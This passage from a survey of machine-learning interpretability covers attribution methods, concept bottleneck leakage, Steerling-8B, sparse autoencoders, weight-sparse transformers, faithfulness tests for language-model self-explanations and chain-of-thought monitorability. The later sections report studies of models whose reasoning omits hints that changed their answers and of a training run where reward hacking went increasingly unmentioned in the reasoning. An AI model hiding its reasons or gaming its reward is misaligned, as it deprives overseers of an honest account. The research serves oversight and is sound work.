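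When the methods were ranked by peak in box, the average correlation between the networks' rankings was 0.35, so a method's rank on one network only weakly predicts its rank on another. Part of the disagreement may be noise. On one network, nine of the eleven methods scored between 88% and 92%, so tiny differences could change their order. The networks also differed in size, and the study used publicly available versions rather than training them all in the same way. It therefore does not show how much of the disagreement comes from architecture alone.

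### The choice of layer

Grad-CAM appears to outperform integrated gradients partly because it explains only the end of a network. Rao and colleagues ran both methods at several depths in seven convolutional networks. Integrated gradients and input-times-gradient localised poorly at the input, improved steadily with depth and roughly matched Grad-CAM at the last layer. Grad-CAM did badly except near the end.

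For many networks, this agreement follows from the algebra. A ResNet averages each of its last feature maps $A^k$ over $Z$ positions and applies a linear classifier, so apart from a constant the logit is

$$S = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

The gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every position, so input-times-gradient and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give position $(i,j)$ the score $\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}/Z$. Grad-CAM gives the same score but sets negative totals to zero.

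Grad-CAM's usual layer does not work for every architecture. The original vision transformer classifies an image from one special token, so its final outputs for the image patches have no effect on the logit and their gradients are zero. Nishankar and colleagues had to apply Grad-CAM at the start of the last block instead.

But depth does not explain every difference. LRP with suitable rules localised well at all depths. In DiFull, where each image in a grid has its own classifier, Rao and colleagues included two images of the same class. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, so at the last layer it highlighted both images, although only one could affect the logit. Input-times-gradient uses the gradient at each position, so at the same layer it correctly gave no credit to the image that could not affect the logit.

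## Concept explanations built into a model or fitted afterwards

B-cos networks have built-in explanations in terms of pixels. To get explanations in terms of concepts, developers can either train a model to compute with named concepts or train an ordinary model and then look for concepts in its activations.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. A network $g$ scores each named concept in the input, and a function $f$ computes the output from those scores. Training needs examples labelled with concepts $c$ as well as answers $y$. A common version trains both parts together to minimise

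$$L_y\bigl(f(g(x)),\,y\bigr) + \lambda\,L_c\bigl(g(x),\,c\bigr),$$

where $L_y$ penalises wrong answers and $L_c$ penalises wrong concept scores. The scores are a built-in explanation, and they also let people correct the model. A radiologist who notices bone spurs that the model missed can raise the score for that concept, and $f$ will recompute the diagnosis.

The main weakness of this design is concept leakage, which occurs when a concept's score carries information that the concept does not contain. Suppose a model has to distinguish crows from blackbirds using only the concept "black wings". Both species have black wings, so the concept's true value is always 1 and should allow no better than 50% accuracy if the two species are equally common. But if $g$ gives crows a score of 0.9 and blackbirds 0.8, $f$ can set a threshold at 0.85 and classify every bird correctly. The concept predictions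 are also correct once rounded, yet "black wings" does not explain why the model chose "crow". Correcting the scores to 1 reduces accuracy to 50%, because $f$ then classifies every bird as a crow.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. The leakage here is 50 percentage points. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a less artificial example, in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the name helps it predict "male". Such leakage can occur even when concept accuracy is high.

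One remedy is a hard bottleneck, which passes on only rounded concept predictions (*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025). In the bird example, this would remove the leakage but cut accuracy to 50%. Researchers can also test for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training examples and retraining. A model that still predicts well must be using information other than the labelled concepts. Using this test and a second one, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in label-free concept bottlenecks, which get their concept labels from other models instead of people. The final classifier was using class information in the continuous scores.

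*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because real concept lists are rarely complete. A model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless that information reaches the output some other way. Correcting the concept scores can still work despite leakage if training also minimises the prediction error when every concept has its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that users can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concept scores, but points out that an incomplete concept list causes the same problem without leakage.

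This is a good defence of leaky models as accurate tools that people can correct, but a weaker defence of their explanations. If a model has too few concepts and no leakage, its lower accuracy at least makes the problem visible. With leakage, the model can be accurate while the explanation lists "black wings" for a prediction that also depends on other information. A third option is to pass the extra information through a separate channel and report how much of the prediction depends on it.

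### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, takes this third option. Its developers, Madsen and colleagues, first needed a list of concepts broad enough for a general corpus. They had a language model tag 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. They grouped these tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,700 concepts. A smaller model then labelled each passage of the training corpus with these concepts.

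Steerling-8B is trained to restore randomly masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Its training inputs include the mask symbol, so that symbol can represent an absent token, as it can for text classifiers fine-tuned on masked text.

The concept module comes after the last transformer layer and splits the hidden state $h$, the vector from which the model computes its logits, into three parts:

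$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon .$$

Each named concept has a learned vector $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The second sum covers about 100,000 more concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what the two sums leave out. Multiplying each part by a token's output weights $W_y$ gives that part's contribution to the token's logit.

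Suppose the hidden state is $(3, 2)$ and the weights for the token "judge" are $(1, 2)$, so the logit is $3 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 7$. With two named concepts, the decomposition might be:

| Part | Vector | Contribution to "judge" |
|---|---|---|
| "Legal language", activation 0.9 | 0.9 × (2, 0) = (1.8, 0) | 1.8 |
| "Court", activation 0.5 | 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| Unlabelled concepts | (0.6, 1) | 2.6 |
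| Residual | (0.6, 0.5) | 1.6 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 7.0 |

The sum is exact only because the residual is defined as the remainder. Replacing the vector for "court" with an arbitrary one would change the residual, but the total would still be 7. An exact sum is therefore not evidence that the concepts mean anything or that the model depends on them.

Training uses one loss to tie the named concepts' activations to the labels and another to make the unlabelled concepts represent what the named ones miss. It also drops the residual at random, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model learns to rely on the concepts instead.

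The contributions, like other explanations of a single logit, can change even when the predictions stay the same. Subtracting $(0, 2)$ from every token's output weights would reduce the contribution of "court" to "judge" from 1.0 to 0 without changing any probability.

### What the design guarantees

Madsen and colleagues add three conditions to agreement and validity, and call a model inherently interpretable if it meets all five for a stated kind of attribution. Some of them follow from the design of Steerling-8B, while others depend on measurements:

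| Condition | Requirement | Support in Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables that receive scores take part in computing the output | By construction |
| Agreement | Scores predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance | By construction for edits to the final sum |
| Validity | Training covered the states that the intervention produces | By design for masked tokens; extra training for concept edits |
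| Interpretation | Each concept's description matches what its variable encodes | Measured: average rating of 3.77 out of 5 |
| Coverage | The scored variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction | Measured: 87.6%, including unlabelled concepts |

The contributions are guaranteed to predict the effect of a change only if it is made in the final sum and the residual stays fixed. Switching off "court" there, for example, lowers the logit for "judge" by exactly 1.0. But to steer the model's text towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues add that concept's vector to the hidden states from an earlier layer onwards. Later layers can respond nonlinearly, so the contributions do not predict the result exactly.

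For input attribution, they use integrated gradients with the mask symbol as the baseline. The model was trained on both ends of the path from mask to token, but not on the blends in between, so their description of the path as running through states the model was trained on is too strong.

Their first attempt at steering shows why validity matters. In a late pretraining checkpoint, about a third of the tested concepts never activated, however strongly they added the concept's vector. They attributed this to the lack of such interventions in training, so they added four short phases of practice with them. In a small comparison, this raised a combined score for concept expression and text quality from 1.09 to 1.19 out of 2, with little effect on other benchmarks.

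The evidence for interpretation is weaker. In a human study of 34 concepts, participants saw words typical of passages with a given label and rated how well different names fitted. Names from the concept list averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72. These results support the concept list, but they don't show what the model's own variables encode. The rating in the table is more direct evidence of that, because a language model judged whether the tokens promoted by each concept vector match the concept's name.

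Neither test rules out leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Its contribution would be numerically correct, but its name would describe only part of what it encodes. Early in training, they limited leakage by often passing the true concept labels to the output layer instead of the model's predictions. They phased this out by the end of the main training, so the model could then store extra information in its activations. None of their four main interpretability metrics tests for leakage directly.

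The 87.6% coverage figure counts unlabelled concepts as well as named ones, so readable concepts may account for less than 87.6% of the prediction. Coverage is the share of the total absolute contribution that comes from these two groups, and the residual supplies the remaining 12% or so. In the "judge" example, coverage would be 77%, although the named concepts contribute only 40%. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual, but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it, which fits Espinosa Zarlenga's point about incomplete concept lists.

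### Scaling and cost

To measure the effect of the concept module, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it on the same data, over a thousandfold range in the amount of compute. They found a small, fixed change in how loss falls with compute, with no growing penalty. Because the concept list is fixed, the module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The oversized module holds back the smallest models, which makes the improvement with scale look somewhat steeper than it is.

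All four interpretability metrics improved with compute among the small models, but forecasts for Steerling-8B varied in accuracy. The fit based on compute alone predicted a coverage of 91.5% and a concept rating of 3.87, slightly above the actual 87.6% and 3.77. For the overlap between named and unlabelled concepts, where lower is better, the same fit predicted 2.16 and a second fit predicted 0.62, while the actual value was 1.55. This overlap had risen sharply in the last third of pretraining, so more training did not always make the model easier to interpret.

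Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It averaged 51.6% over seven benchmarks, while the six other models averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. The gap was larger among instruction-tuned models, where Steerling-8B scored 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

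These comparisons do not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the other models used different data and training methods. The experiments comparing models with and without the module are better evidence, but they involve much smaller models. All of these results come from the developer.

### Sparse autoencoders

For a model without a concept layer, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a few active features out of many. The idea rests on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time. For an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

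$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparse features. Some newer versions, such as TopK, keep only the $k$ largest activations. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it. This objective doesn't require the original model to use the features, and more than one set of features may fit.

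The number of available features, called the dictionary size, affects which features an autoencoder learns. Suppose a model represents "red" as $(1, 0)$, "circle" as $(0, 1)$ and a red circle as $(1, 1)$. An autoencoder with two features of length 1 reconstructs the red circle by activating "red" and "circle" at strength 1 each, so the sparsity term is 2. With a third feature, $(0.71, 0.71)$, it can reconstruct the red circle with one activation of 1.41, which lowers the sparsity term to 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the larger one has a "red circle" feature, and its "red" feature no longer activates for red circles.

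The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order but different seeds. They paired the features of the two and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 between the encoder vectors and also between the decoder vectors. Only 42% of about 33,000 features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Even with nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of features appeared in only one autoencoder.

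Larger dictionaries and more simultaneously active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with the penalty shown above were more consistent than TopK versions. Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the closest match in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. Failing to find a feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks that concept. Steerling-8B avoids part of this problem because its named concepts stay the same in every training run, but its unlabelled concepts are not fixed in this way.

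The training text probably matters too, mainly because of how often each concept occurs in it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and TopK recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost entirely the most common ones. This suggests that an autoencoder trained on general web text could miss a medical concept that one trained on hospital notes would find, though the evidence is indirect because the experiment did not vary real text.

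### Random baselines and the case for autoencoders

If features can have clear meanings and still vary with the seed, a clear meaning may be weak evidence of what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by fitting autoencoders to Pythia models with trained weights and with random ones. A language model described each feature from the text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, these judgments scored similarly for trained and random weights. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance.

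A random network may pass on structure that is already present in language, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word even if the network has learned nothing. But Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The usual scores did not reflect this difference.

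Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Using activations from Gemma-2-2B, they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they restricted either the features' directions or the patterns that activate them to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted the features, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

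The baseline that came closest overall was only partly random. It kept each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to that start. Completely fixing the directions or the activation patterns lowered explained variance more, from 0.85 to about 0.6. The results are strong evidence that common benchmarks are too easy to pass, but not that autoencoders learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

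Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend the method in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Together, though, they occupied similar regions of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed.

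This makes seed dependence less worrying for someone who wants a broad picture of a layer. It still matters if an explanation or a safety monitor depends on one particular feature, since training with another seed might divide the same region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable autoencoders by pooling features from several seeds, without losing explained variance. A researcher who can't train with several seeds could at least check whether an important feature reappears with a second one.

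### Weight-sparse transformers

A third approach is to train a model whose internal connections are simple enough to trace, without choosing any concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models for Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

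Researchers compared sparse and dense models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of connected units) that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar overall performance. Removing only the circuit's units severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

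The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark. Unlike a list of concept contributions, this explanation describes each step between the input and the output.

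Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new error is better evidence of fidelity than a high deletion score on familiar inputs. However, the researchers chose the three circuits they studied closely because those circuits seemed simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's work.

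The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both for training and for use. For a fixed model size, reducing the number of nonzero weights simplifies circuits but worsens performance. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think this type of model is unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

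They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests used a dense model with four layers, so it is unclear whether bridges would work for larger models.

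Later work looked at single weights rather than whole circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually. The study covered one of the coding models from Gao and colleagues and a sparse model trained on simple stories, so the finding extends beyond code but has not yet been shown for large models.

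## Explanations that language models write themselves

Concept modules and sparse training take a lot of extra work, but a language model will write a reason for any answer on request. The reason usually sounds sensible because every stage of ordinary training rewards sensible text. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in human-written documents. Later stages reward answers that people like or that pass an automatic check. None of these stages compares the stated reason with the computation behind the answer.

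*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems that come with a hint, where 75% of the hints are correct. Copying the hint therefore gives about 75% accuracy without any arithmetic. The model could write out a calculation that ends at the hinted number, and a reward for correct answers would score this text the same as a real solution.

### Reasons before and after the answer

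A self-explanation that comes after an answer can't have influenced it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, describe the answer $Y$ and the explanation $Z$ as

$$Y = f(X, U_Y), \qquad Z = g(X, Y, U_Z),$$

where $X$ is the prompt and the two $U$ terms are hidden influences, such as tendencies the model picked up in training. The explanation depends on the question and the answer, but $U_Y$ does not have to appear in it.

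A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, can help produce the answer because the model reads its own words as it continues. Cheah and colleagues use "causal faithfulness" for whether the answer depends on this text, and "explanatory faithfulness" for whether the text reveals what drove the answer. Suppose a user's suggestion of answer B leads the model to write a long argument for B that never mentions the suggestion. If deleting the argument would change the answer, then the answer depends on the text, but the text still omits the reason the model argued for B.

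Herrewijnen and colleagues note that prompts for self-explanations affect accuracy, which suggests that the prompts change how the model decides. An explanation that a model gives while deciding may therefore not apply when the same model answers without explaining.

### Testing with hints

The usual test of an explanation's faithfulness is to change one thing in the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it. The dilemma in which GPT-5.2 drove on or swerved depending on the victims' sex was such a test. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added phrases such as "I think the answer is (A)" to questions. The phrases changed models' answers, but the models' reasoning often didn't mention them, according to *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025). Later studies that the paper cites suggest that models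 trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length do better, though not perfectly.

*CRoS* (2026) describes a more careful version of the test. It uses only open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. A switch to that answer is therefore unlikely to be an ordinary mistake or a guess. The score is the share of switched answers for which the model's reasoning cites the hint as an influence.

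Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the same reasoning could count as an admission in one study but not in another. *CRoS* uses another language model to check for an explicit acknowledgement that the hint had an influence. The judge in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) also accepts indirect signs, such as calling an option "what is expected", and statements that reject the hint.

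A model could also get a perfect score by mentioning every hint, whether or not it mattered. Cheah and colleagues therefore use a measure called Phi-CCT, which correlates influence with mention over all cases:

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of influential hints that the explanation mentions and omits, and $c$ and $d$ are the same counts for harmless hints. If 50 of 100 hints are influential, and the model mentions 40 of those and 10 of the harmless ones, $\phi$ is 0.6. If it mentions all 100, $\phi$ counts as zero.

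These tests also need a baseline for random variation, because a model that samples its words can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore argue that a single run is not definitive evidence of faithfulness.

### Altering the reasoning or the input

In another test from 2023, Lanham and colleagues removed part of a model's written reasoning or inserted a mistake, then let the model continue to an answer. According to a summary by Cheah and colleagues, the test showed that models do not reliably use their written reasoning to decide.

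Suppose a model's written reasoning for 17 × 6 + 8 contains "17 × 6 = 102", and a researcher changes 102 to 112. If the model now answers 120, it followed the edited text. If it still answers 110, it may have ignored the written reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. An unchanged answer is therefore ambiguous, especially for a strong model on an easy problem.

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether it is faithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) deliberately creates after-the-fact reasoning by giving a model the correct answer and asking for a clear, convincing derivation. It compares these derivations with solutions the model worked out without being told the answer, and concludes that metric-based detection of unfaithful reasoning fails where models are wrong.

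Short self-explanations can be tested more directly. If a model names the words that decided its answer, a researcher can remove them and see whether the answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested whether ten models, with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, could edit a text so as to reverse their own prediction about it. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences in which one may or may not follow from the other. The share of edits that reversed the prediction rose by 12 points with each doubling of model size. There are about six doublings between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, so the difference between the smallest and largest models was very large.

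Larger models also placed more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence. When the researchers had models name the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and matched people's markings better, but they reversed fewer predictions, so the explanations fit the models' behaviour less well even though they looked better.

Large models probably explain their own classifications less well than the effect of size suggests. Adding "but I hated every minute" to a glowing film review would make almost any classifier label it negative, whatever words had made it positive. A large model may therefore succeed simply because it is better at writing a negative review. The edits mostly stayed close to the original texts, which limits this problem but does not remove it.

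### Training on explanations built to be faithful

Doi and colleagues tried to improve self-explanations through training. Nobody can write down the faithful explanation of a model's answer, so the researchers built explanations that were likely to pass a behavioural test. They scored each word by replacing it with "[REDACTED]" and measuring how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. In "I hate waking up early", for example, replacing "hate" might lower the model's confidence in "negative" the most, so the explanation would be based on "hate".

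They turned the most influential word into training examples in three styles. An attribution explanation names the word. A redaction explanation repeats the sentence with the word blanked out. A counterfactual explanation replaces the word with one that should change the prediction, as in "I love waking up early". They trained two sizes of Tulu-2, a version of Llama 2 that follows instructions. Each model trained on 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from its original instruction training to keep it from forgetting other skills.

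The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed the test before and after training. An explanation passes if removing the named word, or using the model's edited sentence, changes the prediction. Sentiment140 contains social media posts, SNLI contains sentence pairs and AGNews contains news headlines.

| Style and model size | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, 7B | 12.0 → 30.0 | 19.9 → 45.7 | 24.8 → 19.9 |
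| Attribution, 13B | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Redaction, 7B | 10.2 → 27.1 | 24.4 → 35.5 | 23.7 → 32.3 |
| Redaction, 13B | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Counterfactual, 7B | 17.3 → 24.1 | 7.6 → 17.0 | 8.7 → 24.9 |
| Counterfactual, 13B | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Scores rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Training on the correct labels instead made the models much better classifiers but rarely improved their explanations, so greater accuracy does not explain the gains.

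The scores look low partly because many predictions don't depend on any single word. For the 7B model on Sentiment140, even the constructed attributions passed on only 34.2% of a sample of the training data. With two classes, that is close to the best any one-word attribution could do, so 30.0% after training is a strong result.

Attribution training transferred to new tasks better than redaction and counterfactual training, which transferred poorly. Attribution training on Sentiment140 raised the 13B model's score by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on AGNews, although the model had seen no explanations for those tasks. Training still raised attribution scores on Sentiment140 when the models could name any number of words, from 21.6% to 45.1% for the 7B model and from 23.4% to 43.5% for the 13B model. Training in one style also helped with others. On Sentiment140, a 13B model that had learned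 to name supporting words got better at blanking them out and at writing counterfactuals.

This is some evidence that the models learned more than a format. The evidence would be stronger if the test differed more from the training, since both depend on what happens when a word is redacted. Attribution training also cut accuracy on AGNews from 75.0% to 53.2% for the 7B model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the 13B model, although Doi and colleagues, who published these figures, report no significant loss of accuracy. A model that is less sure of its predictions may change them more easily when any word is removed. Removing random words from the same inputs would show how much this matters. The attribution gains on Sentiment140 are more convincing because accuracy rose there. Any gains would also have to persist after the model is compressed for release.

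### Rewarding disclosure

Cheah and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to mention an influence only when it had changed their answer. They inserted a random word or a user's opinion into a prompt and recorded whether the answer changed. For example, adding "secretly" to "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" might change the model's answer about Jordan's motive from helping to taking credit, in which case a faithful explanation would mention "secretly".

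The researchers first used supervised training to teach a model to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed its decision. For random words, the correlation between its answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But this training did not teach the models to disclose the influence in their explanations. When the researchers asked them to explain a decision, the models still tended to write that the word had no effect.

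Reinforcement learning gave a point whenever the explanation mentioned something that had influenced the model or left out something that hadn't. For random words, Phi-CCT reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The ability transferred to new datasets but hardly to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.18 on users' opinions, and Qwen showed no transfer to them. The results for users' opinions are harder to use because the paper gives identical figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for supervised training and reinforcement learning, which may be a reporting error.

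The reward also relied on decisions that Cheah and colleagues recorded before training. They acknowledge that part of the improvement could come from the models' decisions moving closer to those recorded decisions, and they did not measure whether the models became worse at the tasks. The explanations became shorter, particularly when the model detected no influence, so readers get fewer false mentions but less context.

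*Faithfulness as Information Flow* tried four changes to how training updates the model on arithmetic problems that include a hint. All four made the model's reasoning mention the hint substantially more often.

### Effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning

Most developers don't train for faithful explanations, so the effects of ordinary training matter more in practice. Recent work has examined monitorability, which here means how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies this indirectly, through how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and through its controllability, which is how well it follows instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters.

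Pretraining affects the first property. The standard measure of pretraining is perplexity,

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Bigr),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and $T$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for the same strong correlation.

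The more a model can work out before it writes anything, the less its written reasoning has to contain. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, without written reasoning, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Longer tasks presumably still depend more on written steps. OpenAI says some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning.

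The effect of reinforcement learning is less consistent. OpenAI's November study found that it can increase controllability, as can training on text that other models generated. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had reported the opposite for one 7-billion-parameter model, whose controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Neither result is enough to generalize about reinforcement learning. The March study also found that larger models had higher controllability, though none of the 13 models it tested complied with more than 15.4% of the instructions.

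The choice of training problems may explain some of the variation. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made reasoning more informative when the problems were easy or of medium difficulty, but much less so when they were hard. In mathematics, the figures were 0.45 for easy problems, 0.41 for medium and 0.06 for hard. The suggested reason is that a model rarely solves hard problems, so it seldom gets the reward that would make its reasoning more consistent. Allowing longer responses during training also made the reasoning less informative in most subjects. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, but that result concerns how much a model writes when someone uses it, so the two findings don't conflict.

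Whether training rewards a model's reasoning or only its outcomes also affects what the reasoning reveals. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that rewarding only correct outcomes puts less pressure on a model to keep its text readable than earlier training on human data and ratings did. Rewarding the reasoning itself can do more direct damage. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run that did this. In a reward hack, a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, so the hacking had not stopped. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking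 stayed roughly constant.

The November study concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, though it describes both of its measures as imperfect. Neither measure directly tests whether the reasoning matches the model's computation, and a model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write an accurate account. Outsiders often can't check the match either, because many products hide or summarise the reasoning.

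Later training may reverse part of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's own output, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. This stage needs no labels or monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative. In models without such damage, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning. But reasoning can predict an output without explaining it. If the reasoning were only "the answer is B", it would predict the answer perfectly but give no reason for it.

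## Random seeds, retraining and model updates

Two developers who use the same data, loss and architecture can still get different models. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and the common technique of dropout switches off random units at each step. The random seed determines all of these choices. A new seed often leaves accuracy almost unchanged but changes which features the model relies on. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The lender's data, with its two identical columns, is an extreme case because the models agree on every applicant while relying on different columns.

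### Equally good models with different reasons

The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is close to the best achievable:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is a class of models, $L^*$ is the lowest loss in that class and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Nobody can list this set for a neural network. Researchers instead train many networks and keep the ones close to the best, which finds only the models that their training procedure happens to reach.

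Models in the set can disagree about predictions, or make the same prediction for different reasons. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured both in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They measured disagreement about predictions using ambiguity, the share of test examples on which at least two models in the set predict different classes. To compare reasons, they computed the top-$k$ overlap of attributions between pairs of models that predicted the same class for the same input.

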